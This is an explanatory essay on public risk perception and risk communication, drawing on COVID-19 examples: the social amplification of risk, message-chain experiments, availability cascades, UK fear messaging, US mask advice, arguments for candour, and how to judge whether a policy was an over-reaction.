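People's errors also differed by party. In December, Gallup asked what share of infected people needed hospital treatment. The best estimates were between 1% and 5%, but 35% of adults said at least half. That answer was more common among Democrats (41%) than Republicans (28%). In March, conservatives had underestimated growth by more than liberals had. News coverage and party leaders probably contributed to both the overestimates of severity and the underestimates of growth.

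A healthy 25-year-old might have feared the virus far too much while a 75-year-old feared it too little, and the average of their answers could still have looked reasonable. It is therefore too simple to say that these answers show overreaction or complacency. Sunstein's advice to tell people the probability would have made good sense by then, as long as officials gave it separately for each age group.

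### Error or legitimate concern

Experts and the public may also disagree because they care about different things. Sunstein's 2002 article treats fear that ignores probability as a defect and calls for institutions that keep policy from following ungrounded fears. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, argues that calling lay judgements irrational is not entirely accurate. Experts concentrate on expected deaths, while the public also considers whether anyone can control the hazard, whether it could become a catastrophe and how it might affect future generations.

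The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested whether ignorance explains public priorities by asking 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks. They ranked the risks by deaths quite accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual mortality. But these perceptions explained relatively little of what they wanted the government to do, and less than their views on which victims most deserved protection and whether the government should intervene at all. Campaigns that only publicise the death toll may therefore change fewer minds than their organisers expect.

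Expected deaths leave out things that reasonable people care about. A hazard certain to kill 100 people and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million both have 100 expected deaths, but the second could overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities. Expected deaths also leave out fairness. A climber accepts a risk for the pleasure of climbing, while people living beside a chemical plant may bear a similar risk for someone else's profit. Extinction would be irreversible, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake, and it would prevent all future lives, which a count of deaths among people now alive ignores.

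Someone who thinks that people under 45 account for 30% of COVID-19 deaths is still wrong, whatever they value. People can also count dread twice, by letting it inflate their estimate of a hazard's probability and then treating it as a reason to give the same hazard extra weight. One way to tell a factual error from a difference in values is to give people accurate figures and ask again. If their objection disappears, it rested on a mistake about the numbers. If they still object because nobody asked for their consent or because the harm could never be undone, more statistics will not resolve their objection.

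## How news and institutions amplify or damp a risk

Most people learn about a new danger from the news or from someone they know, so other people have usually selected and reworded the information before it reaches them. The social amplification of risk is the process by which people, media and institutions strengthen or weaken signals about a hazard. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and heavy economic losses. Slovic was a co-author, and the framework builds on his work on dread and signal value.

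### From an event to its ripples

The process starts when an event, such as an accident or the discovery of pollution, produces signals, which are pieces of information about the hazard. These pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations: scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station picks out some of the information, interprets it, judges how much it matters and sends on a new message.

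An agency can narrow what the public hears about a risk before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. People were worried about their food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. The public therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

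Heavy news coverage can increase alarm even when it is accurate. Public disputes between experts tend to have the same effect, because they make it seem that nobody understands the hazard. Dramatic details and the images that certain words call up can also increase alarm. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people far beyond Pennsylvania.

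People then act on what they have heard, for example by avoiding a product or demanding regulation. Their behaviour has secondary effects, such as lost sales, lower house prices or more expensive insurance, which can spread to people unconnected to the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers were at first delighted, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%.

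Distrust can spread from one technology to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants remembered assurances that fracking was safe, which made them doubt similar assurances about carbon removal. Roger Bate's argument that Covid is a reason to doubt AI regulators follows the same pattern.

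The reaction can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. Alarm about a vaccine can lead people to refuse it, which exposes them and their neighbours to the disease.

The same stations can weaken a signal, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples from the 1980s are well-documented hazards that attracted relatively little public interest, including smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. People have to ignore most dangers to get through the day, but they may also ignore ones they could easily avoid. According to a study of the American opioid crisis that Kasperson and colleagues summarise, the muted public response before 2011 allowed the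 problem to grow into a national emergency.

### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply a correct level of concern. The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner criticised the framework in 1988, and the James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* restates their objections. Researchers can count how often people write "Zika" on Twitter, but the framework gives them no way to decide how many mentions are too many. "Amplified", like "disproportionate" in discussions of moral panic, may then mean only that the speaker thinks other people worry too much.

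The article also criticizes the use of "amplification" to mean both more attention and more actual harm, which do not always go together. The danger at Grenfell Tower in London had attracted little attention before the 2017 fire, but that does not mean the building was less risky then.

Kasperson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by denying that there is any such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. This is hard to reconcile with their question of why minor risks cause large reactions. Answering it requires deciding which risks are minor, and they used expert assessments to do that.

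In their reply to critics, Kasperson and colleagues cite *Social risk amplification as an attribution* (Busby and Duckett, 2012), which reinterprets amplification as something people attribute to one another when they try to explain why their responses differ. This removes the need for a true baseline, but the concept then cannot be used to settle whether a particular response is excessive. Lind could call the present coverage of AI extinction amplified and Bregman could call it attenuated, and the framework would describe their disagreement well but would not help resolve it.

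The critics also doubt that the framework can predict anything. The 1988 paper left that question to "the test of time". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later funded a project to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification. HSE's *The impact of social amplification of risk on risk communication* (2001) concluded that the framework could not capture the complexity of risk issues in the UK. In 2022 the framework's originators called it "a conceptual framework and not a theory" and defended it as a way to organise evidence and explore hypotheses.

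That is a reasonable defence of a checklist, but a framework that can call a strong reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation fits almost any outcome. Studies with their own baseline provide better evidence. In these studies, the researchers either wrote or chose the original message, or compared audiences who heard different accounts of the same hazard.

### Passing a message down a chain

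Transmission-chain experiments work much like the children's game of whispering a message from person to person. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes one about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical of disputed safety that almost none of the participants had heard of. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views, then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each.

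Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all of them distorted. Different chains also ended with different stories. One was mostly about breastfeeding and another was mostly about Greenpeace protests.

Reassuring statements faded faster than alarming ones. The researchers fitted curves to the number of statements remaining at position *p* in the chain, as a share of the number at the first position:

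positive statements ≈ p^(−0.96)

negative statements ≈ p^(−0.62)

On these curves, about 11% of the positive statements and 24% of the negative ones remain at the tenth position. A message that started evenly balanced would by then be roughly two-thirds negative.

Speakers tended to bend the message towards their own view, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners in turn moved towards the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues represented this in a simulation as

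new concern = old concern + s × (message − old concern)

where concern runs from 0 to 1, "message" is the negative share of the statements that take a side, and *s* is how easily the listener is influenced. If *s* is 0.5, a listener with a concern of 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.6. That listener then passes on a message coloured by the new level of concern. In simulated groups of like-minded people, repeated retelling pushed the message towards whatever the group had believed at the start. A worried group became more alarmed, but an unworried group became more complacent.

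The real participants started out fairly worried about chemicals in general, with an average concern of about 0.65. This may partly explain the drift towards bad news, and a chain discussing something people like might behave differently.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread affects how messages drift as people pass them on, and whether the original facts can undo that drift. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains of written messages. Participants in half the chains wrote about nuclear energy, which they dreaded more, and those in the other half wrote about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message, while in the other, the sixth person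 also read the original articles.

Of the statements that were either positive or negative, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dreaded topics turn negative faster, but when they tested this directly, they found no significant difference between the two topics in how negativity changed from one position to the next. The evidence that people say more negative things about a dreaded topic is therefore stronger than the evidence that negativity grows faster as they retell it.

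Rereading the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20%, and people added more new information. However, the messages about nuclear energy remained more negative than those at the start of the chain, and they were not significantly less negative than messages from people who had not seen the articles. People seem able to get their facts right and still pass on mainly the frightening ones. But this comparison had only seven people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in negativity. People who already knew more about the topic changed their opinions less, which is some reason to inform the public before alarm spreads.

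People do not always make a risk sound more alarming when they pass on news of it. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read the same six articles about triclosan and wrote a message about it for someone else. Those under stress were less concerned and wrote less alarming messages.

Reassurance can also spread faster than a warning. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players in a network could signal safety or danger to their neighbours before a disaster that might or might not strike. Safe signals spread faster than warnings, even when they were false. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played several rounds. When there was a disaster, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further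 in later rounds. A society facing an unfamiliar hazard resembles a group in its first round, although a game cannot reproduce an epidemic, in which evidence builds up over weeks.

### Availability cascades

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall examples. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein describe how this can lead to an availability cascade, the self-reinforcing spread of a belief. The more often people hear about a danger, the more plausible it seems and the more they talk about it, so still more people hear about it.

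Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two kinds of cascade, which often work together. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger treat what others seem to believe as evidence. If ten neighbours stop drinking the tap water, the eleventh may assume that the others know something, even if nine of them merely copied the first. In a reputational cascade, people say what will win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. A politician who doubts that a chemical is harmful may still vote to ban it to avoid seeming indifferent to children's health. Better information can stop an informational cascade, but it will do little for someone who already knows the facts and is afraid to repeat them. Campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", can set off either kind by keeping a danger in the news.

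One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* publicised a report by an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which warned that Alar could give children cancer. Apple sales fell, some schools stopped serving apples, and within months the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States. Both mechanisms could have contributed, because parents knew too little about Alar to judge the broadcast for themselves, and schools that kept serving apples risked looking careless.

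Kuran and Sunstein present the Alar scare as out of proportion to the evidence. The journalist Elliott Negin had already disputed that account in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1996. The EPA regarded a breakdown product of Alar as a probable cause of cancer in humans, and had announced before the television broadcast that it intended to ban Alar. The broadcast may have exaggerated the danger and hastened the outcome, but the EPA was already concerned.

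True beliefs can spread by cascade too. Most people who accept that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study on it and rely on what everyone else seems to know. A cascade therefore explains why a belief became popular without showing that the belief is false. Cascades can also spread complacency, if people see that nobody around them is worried and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

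### COVID-19 in the news

Heavy news coverage of one danger can evidently reduce the attention given to others, as it did during the pandemic. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) collected 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and used software to sort them by topic. During the outbreak, the number of articles about health risks rose by 2,368%, and risk news of all kinds rose by 72%, but the opioid crisis and women's health received less attention.

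A pandemic that kills millions deserves heavy coverage, so these counts cannot show that there was too much. Tone is a somewhat better test, because it should become more positive when the news improves. In *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) used word choice to measure the tone of English-language articles published from January 2020. About nine in ten stories from major American outlets were negative, compared with about half in major outlets elsewhere and about two-thirds of articles in scientific journals. American coverage was negative even about vaccine trials and school reopenings. Stories about rising cases outnumbered stories about falling cases by more than five to one, even when new cases were falling.

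The last finding is the strongest sign of amplification, because case counts provide a baseline and the coverage did not follow them. Readers encouraged this by preferring negative stories. But negative coverage can be accurate, and an outlet could reasonably keep warning people during a lull between waves. The study also did not measure whether the coverage made anyone more afraid than they should have been.

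Two Fox News programmes provide evidence that news coverage can damp people's response to a risk. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity, whose programme aired an hour later, played it down until the middle of March. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 1,000 Fox viewers aged 55 or over for *Misinformation During a Pandemic*. Compared with other Fox viewers, Hannity's viewers started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often and cancelling travel, about five days later, and Carlson's viewers about three days earlier.

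To see whether this affected health, the researchers compared counties by how much people watched *Hannity* relative to *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. Counties where *Hannity*'s relative viewership was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much counties vary) had about 30% more cases in mid-March and a little over 20% more deaths two weeks later. A few days could matter this much because cases were growing exponentially.

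People who prefer Hannity may differ from people who prefer Carlson in ways that affect their risk of infection. The researchers therefore also used differences in when people usually watch television in the evening. Where Fox was popular and more people watched television during Hannity's hour, more of them saw his programme for reasons that had little to do with their views of the virus. These places also had more cases and deaths. The method still assumes that viewing habits have no other connection with the spread of infection, and the estimates cover the start of the first wave, when deaths were still few. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that playing down a danger can kill people, because both audiences watched the same network and faced the same virus.

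## Reassurance, fear and candour in public messages

Officials influence how people see a danger, and their messages usually have more than one purpose. Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between the people who assess or manage it and the people it may harm. It can aim to inform people's own choices, to change their behaviour, or to keep their trust for the next time.

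Telling people the truth about their own risk can conflict with persuading them to protect others. In spring 2020, a healthy 25-year-old who was given an accurate infection fatality rate might have gone on seeing friends, because most of the danger was to other people. Exaggerating the risk might have kept them at home, but it would have left them with a false belief about it and less reason to listen to later messages if they found out.

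### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, has used the same formula since the 1980s:

risk = hazard + outrage

"Risk" here means perceived risk. Hazard is the harm that experts expect, and outrage is everything else that upsets people about a danger, such as having no choice, no control or no reason to trust the people in charge. Outrage overlaps with Slovic's dread, but it also depends on how the people in charge behave. A company that hides a chemical leak increases the outrage without changing the hazard. The formula is a slogan and can't be used for calculation, because deaths and distrust have no common unit.

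Sandman uses the levels of hazard and outrage to decide what kind of message a situation needs. If the hazard is low and the outrage high, officials should calm people, mainly by listening, admitting mistakes and sharing control. If the hazard is high and the outrage low, they should alert people. If both are high, they should help frightened people cope with their fear and act sensibly.

In February 2020, whether to calm or alert people depended on the size of the hazard, which nobody knew. Sunstein advised calming them. Sandman and his colleague Jody Lanard have long advised officials not to over-reassure. They think people often go through an "adjustment reaction" to a new danger, a short period of extra vigilance when they check the news too often or buy supplies early. They consider this a useful rehearsal, and think officials who scold people for it waste a chance to help them prepare.

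### Expecting the public to tire

In early March 2020 the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers to hold back restrictions until infections were nearer their peak, to limit social and economic disruption. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, also doubted that people would comply for long. Whitty told the public that people start with the best of intentions but "enthusiasm at a certain point starts to flag", a remark that The Independent later quoted.

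The argument that became known as "behavioural fatigue" assumes that compliance declines with time and that restrictions do the most good when infections are highest. If so, a government that starts early would use up people's willingness to comply before the peak.

Papers by SPI-B, SAGE's own group of behavioural scientists, gave the argument little support. In advice written before the lockdown, SPI-B (2024) told SAGE that there was little evidence on how well people would adhere to any of the measures and that its comments rested on expert opinion. In another paper, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the group mentioned that long isolation might reduce adherence, but because of the economic and practical problems it would cause. A government can ease those problems with sick pay or food deliveries, but can do little about a general loss of enthusiasm except wait. That March, more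 than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. Robert West, a member of SPI-B, told The Independent in July that there was "no science behind the idea", though he did not blame Whitty for raising it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, reached much the same conclusion. In the executive summary of its report on decision-making, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Hallett found that the concept "had no grounding in behavioural science" and proved damaging when the government needed to act sooner and more decisively. The second volume, Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), adds that Downing Street and the Cabinet Office had their own behavioural teams. With several groups at work, nobody was clearly accountable for such advice. Heneghan and Jefferson, in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*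 (2025), complain that the Inquiry did not explore why advisers accepted the concept so uncritically.

It is still plausible that people get tired of restrictions. Oliver (2020), in *Separating behavioural science from the herd*, thought it reasonable to suppose that people would eventually find a strict lockdown hard to follow. SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) reported high adherence on 1 April, but the lockdown was then only nine days old. Anna Petherick and colleagues later found, in surveys from 14 countries, that during 2020 people reported gradually less physical distancing but more mask-wearing, which takes less effort.

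Even if compliance wears off, that alone does not justify waiting while cases double every three to four days, as SAGE estimated they were doing by 23 March. Hallett thought that tighter restrictions before 16 March might have shortened the lockdown or conceivably made it unnecessary. Starting early can therefore reduce the total compliance a government has to ask for.

In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the psychologist Stephen Reicher, another SPI-B participant, attributed the delay to a view of the public as irrational and therefore part of the problem. This resembles elite panic, except that the officials expected the public to grow weary rather than panic. In *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, Pagel blames the neglect of behavioural science for late interventions and thousands of deaths. That probably puts too much weight on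 one cause. SAGE was also worried about the harm restrictions would do, and until 13 March it greatly underestimated how many people had the virus.

### Raising the sense of threat

Within two weeks the worry had changed from people giving up on the rules too soon to people not following them enough. On 20 March SAGE asked SPI-B how well people were following the advice and how to increase adherence. Using data it described as not ideal, SPI-B (2025) reported that between 37% and 54% of people who were supposed to be shielding, because the virus was especially dangerous to them, were still seeing friends or relatives from other households.

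The group prepared *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) for a SAGE meeting held on the day Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown. Two members drafted the paper and nine others commented. It set out ten options for the general public, including clearer instructions, social approval, help with food and money, and legal compulsion.

SPI-B wrote that a substantial number of people still did not feel personally threatened, possibly because few people in their demographic group were dying. One option it listed, which later became notorious, was to increase the sense of threat among "those who are complacent, using hard-hitting emotional messaging". SPI-B added in the next sentence that, to work, the messages must also make clear what people can do to reduce the threat.

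The condition comes from research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. In the communication researcher Kim Witte's 1992 model, people who see a threat first judge how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. They then judge whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out, which Witte calls efficacy. People who feel threatened but capable deal with the danger, while those who feel helpless deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the news or denying the problem.

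SPI-B cited a 2013 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok. Only six of the experiments had varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did. Threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues reached a less strict conclusion from a much larger set of experiments with about 27,000 participants. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that told people what to do worked better, but those that did not do so did not generally backfire. However, the larger analysis also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

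In May 2020 the British government replaced "Stay Home" with "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives", a slogan that appealed to fear without telling people clearly what to do. David Halpern, head of the Behavioural Insights Team, told the Inquiry that it "provokes fear and anxiety, but with no clear call to action". Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, said she did not know what "stay alert" meant, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland declined to use the slogan. The government had not consulted SPI-B about it.

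### The charge of manipulation

The journalist Laura Dodsworth argued in her 2021 book *A State of Fear* that the British government had deliberately frightened the public into obedience, and cited the SPI-B paper as a main piece of evidence. One member of SPI-B, the psychologist Gavin Morgan, told her that using fear as a means of control was not ethical.

Other advisers replied that the paper listed options, that the group had mostly recommended supporting people, and that it did not run the campaigns. Their evidence to the Inquiry supports the last point. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said he did not think the group itself had any particular involvement in specific campaigns. Johnson's director of communications, Lee Cain, developed "Stay Home" with an outside agency and a few political advisers.

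The evidence against ministers is stronger. In private messages in December 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, discussed when to announce a new variant and proposed to "frighten the pants off everyone" with it. The messages, which *The Daily Telegraph* published in 2023, show that a senior minister wanted to use fear, but not that he got the idea from SPI-B.

The advisers' reply does not address everything they wrote. People reassured by the low death rate in their group may have been right about their own risk. A true but frightening message corrects a mistake when given to a 75-year-old who feels safe, but raising a healthy 25-year-old's sense of *personal* threat could create one. The same paper offered an honest alternative for young people: explaining that they could infect others. It rated the likely side effects of that message as positive, while those of increasing personal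 threat "could be negative".

The paper's evidence for the threat option was also thin. It cited a finding from Hong Kong that people who understood the risk well were more likely to keep their distance, which supports explaining the risk but only indirectly supports frightening people.

### What frightening messages achieved

Charles Dorison and colleagues (2022) ran the largest experiment on the tone of COVID-19 messages, with 15,929 participants in 84 countries. They randomly assigned people to read the same health advice framed as either a loss or a gain. The loss version warned that people who didn't follow the advice could endanger themselves and others, and the gain version said that people who followed it could protect themselves and others. The loss version made people report more anxiety but had little or no effect on their intention to follow the advice, their views on policy or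 their interest in further information. These results were consistent across 560 ways of processing and analysing the data.

The experiment is good evidence that small changes of wording do not increase compliance. It is weaker evidence about "hard-hitting" campaigns, because one sentence on a screen is a mild treatment and people had already heard a great deal about the virus. All outcomes also came from a single online session, so nobody observed whether participants later stayed at home.

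In *Compliance without fear* (2021), Frederik Jørgensen, Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen surveyed more than 26,000 people in eight Western democracies during the first wave. Respondents who felt they knew what to do and could do it reported taking more precautions, and this sense of efficacy predicted their behaviour better than fear did. This suggests that governments can get people to comply by making precautions clear and easy. But the researchers did not experimentally vary how capable or afraid people felt. Taking precautions may have made people feel capable, and some respondents may have exaggerated how careful they were.

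Evidence of actual behaviour is scarcer, and it points to a different problem, which is that some people did more than the rules required. Hallett cites polling that found 94% of the public had seen and understood "Stay Home". Building work could legally continue, yet the Treasury found that 56% of the construction workforce was not working by May 2020. Simon Stevens, the chief executive of NHS England, worried that a slogan about protecting the health service would lead people to put off care for cancer or heart disease, and on 25 April NHS England started a campaign to bring patients back. The message cannot explain all of this, because builders may have been ill or short of materials, and patients had good reason to fear catching the virus in hospital.

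Some critics think the damage from public messages built up over time. In *Unsustainable Alarmism*, published in The New Atlantis, Taylor Dotson argues that crisis language suits a flood but not a danger that lasts for years. He thinks it turned disagreement into a test of character and drew attention away from lasting improvements such as better ventilation. In *Calm-mongering*, typingmonkeys makes nearly the opposite complaint, that experts and officials responded to each piece of bad news about reinfection, new variants or airborne spread with reassurance that later proved wrong. Neither essay measures the effect of tone on behaviour. Both essays and Hallett agree that ventilation got too little attention. SAGE had endorsed the importance of ventilation by July 2020, but the British government did not add "fresh air" to its main slogan until March 2021.

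### The American advice on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the virus, and that a shortage among health workers would put everyone at risk. In a television interview on 8 March, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said there was no reason for people to walk around in masks, and also mentioned shortages.

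On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed the advice. It recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep their distance, and asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles, to health workers. The agency explained that people without symptoms could pass on the virus, so covering their faces might protect others.

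Critics describe the original advice as a noble lie, a falsehood told for the public good. Fauci gave them some support in June, when he said in an interview that public health experts had been concerned about the short supply of masks. But he had evidently said much the same in private as in public, which counts against the charge. On 5 February he told Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, by email that a typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out the virus and that masks were mainly for infected people.

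Officials seem to have held a sincere but overconfident view, and the shortage gave them a reason not to examine it. They had little good evidence that masks protected the wearer from this virus, but that did not show that masks were ineffective. The message also seemed contradictory. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out in *The New York Times* that March that people could not see why masks would protect doctors and nurses but nobody else. Part of the explanation was that health workers have closer contact with patients and are trained to fit respirators, but a short message telling people not to buy masks did not convey this.

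### The argument for candour

The case for telling people the truth even when it is unwelcome rests on four claims:

- People usually find out when officials have hidden or shaded the facts.
- They then trust those officials less.
- Officials will need that trust later, for example when a vaccine arrives.
- Most people respond to bad news sensibly enough that candour does little harm in the meantime.

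If all four are true, candour is the better policy over a long emergency, even if it reduces compliance at first.

The best experimental evidence concerns trust. In experiments published in 2021, Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly described the vaccine's good or bad features. Disclosing drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

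Candour therefore made people less willing to be vaccinated, but vague messages did not persuade them either. Petersen and colleagues measured trust and willingness through survey answers. They did not observe who was vaccinated, or whether people who trusted the authorities more were more willing to follow their advice a year later.

The mask case fits the claim that people find out when officials withhold information. The CDC reversed its advice against public mask-wearing after five weeks, and Fauci mentioned the shortage in public two months after that. Events can expose over-optimism just as plainly. On 19 March 2020 Johnson said Britain could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks, but the last legal restrictions in England ended 101 weeks later.

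The claim that candour does little harm is harder to defend in the case of masks. If Adams had said that masks might well help but that hospitals were running out, modest purchases by many households could have emptied the shelves, as in Britain, and left nurses without masks. If one American in ten had bought a box of 50, they would have taken about 1.65 billion masks, when the federal stockpile held roughly 40 million.

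This objection shows that a frank statement on its own could have done harm, but not that the misleading one prevented any. Shops were already running out of masks when Adams wrote, and telling people that doctors badly needed them suggested that they were worth having. The government could also have reduced the harm of candour by limiting purchases, reserving medical masks for hospitals and suggesting home-made cloth coverings, which the CDC did in April, though officials would have had to admit that the evidence for cloth was weak.

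Research on fear appeals also recommends giving people something useful to do, and doing so makes an honest warning safer. Saying in advance that the advice may change helps too. Ann John, who co-chaired SPI-B, told the Inquiry that admitting uncertainty avoids later accusations of a U-turn, which can reduce adherence. Officials can be candid without explaining every detail. Scotland packed five instructions into the acronym FACTS, and a 2021 study found that only 1% of people could recall all five, while 38% recalled none. Japan asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, which identified the sources of danger and let people judge new situations for themselves.

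## What makes a response an over-reaction

Officials must decide how much to do about a danger, and critics often say later that they did too much. The political scientist Moshe Maor defines over-reaction in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without offsetting objective or perceived benefits. In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014), Maor defines under-reaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

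The problem with the words "or perceived" is that a policy could then count as an over-reaction simply because people think it is one, and even experts disagree about which policies are. In a survey reported in *Pandemic preparedness systems and diverging COVID-19 responses within similar public health regimes*, Danish experts were more likely than Norwegian or Swedish ones to say that their country had over-reacted up to October 2020, while Swedish experts more often saw under-reaction. Meyer (2016) argues in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that such opinions are worth studying but cannot replace a careful assessment of the policy. It is clearer to call a response an over-reaction when its costs exceed its benefits, as Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) do in *Incomplete assessments*, and to treat its popularity as a separate question.

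A government's motive is also separate from whether its response is an over-reaction. Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, blame lockdown decisions on fear and on governments copying one another. That may explain the decisions, but a frightened government can still choose the right measure. Politicians may also over-react on purpose to please voters, as Maor argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019), and a deliberate over-reaction does the same harm as a fearful one.

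The costs and benefits of a response can also be judged ex ante, using what decision-makers knew or could have found out when they acted, or ex post, using what happened. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money ex post but made no mistake. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, according to Meyer, WHO correctly predicted the spread of the virus but was slow to recognise that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. Whether they did so ex ante depends on when they could have known how lethal the virus was. The same measure can be sensible in one month and an over-reaction a few months later, so any judgement of over-reaction has to refer to a particular time.

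### The proportionality test applied to schools

Courts in Germany, Canada and elsewhere use a four-part test to decide whether a government measure may restrict a right, and public health ethicists use similar criteria. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it can advance that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. The harm it does must not outweigh the good.

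School closure easily passes the first part if the aim is to slow infection and keep hospitals working. Protecting pupils is a weaker justification, since the virus killed only about one in 43,000 infected seven-year-olds.

The suitability of school closures was less certain. *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020) warned that they could backfire if children met anyway or spent more time with elderly relatives. Whether closures were necessary depends on the alternatives, such as smaller classes, open windows, masks and regular testing, or closing bars before schools. Tests and masks were scarce in March 2020, but a government that closed schools a year later had more alternatives to rule out.

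The last part of the test is the hardest, because older people gained most of the protection while children suffered most of the harm. Bavli and colleagues cite American evidence that pupils lost more learning in districts with less in-person teaching and in those serving more Black students. The test requires weighing these losses against infections prevented, but it includes no rule for how much weight each should get.

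Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the test in November 2021 to a law that had closed schools in districts with more than 165 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. The court recognised a right to schooling but upheld the closures because the evidence was uncertain, parliament's interpretation of it was defensible and the closures were temporary. A government that passes such a test had a reasonable case at the time, but its policy may still have done more harm than good.

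Later reviews can fail to weigh the harms of a response against its benefits. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 articles in the medical journal *The BMJ* that reviewed the British, Canadian and American responses to COVID-19. Harms from the measures took up less than 1% of the text, and no article compared costs with benefits. Counting words is a crude method, but a review that looks only for under-reaction is unlikely to find over-reaction.

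### A rule for acting under uncertainty

A simple rule makes the ex ante comparison explicit. Act if

p × e × L > C

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose that L is 100, C is 2 and e is 0.5. The measure is worth taking if p is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If p is 10%, the possible costs are these:

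| | Disaster was coming | No disaster was coming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 52 | 2 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Acting is right, even though nine times in ten the disaster would not have happened anyway and the government will have spent 2 for nothing. Anyone who judges the policy only by what happened will usually call it an over-reaction. To apply the rule, the government needs to know only whether p is above or below 4%, not its exact value.

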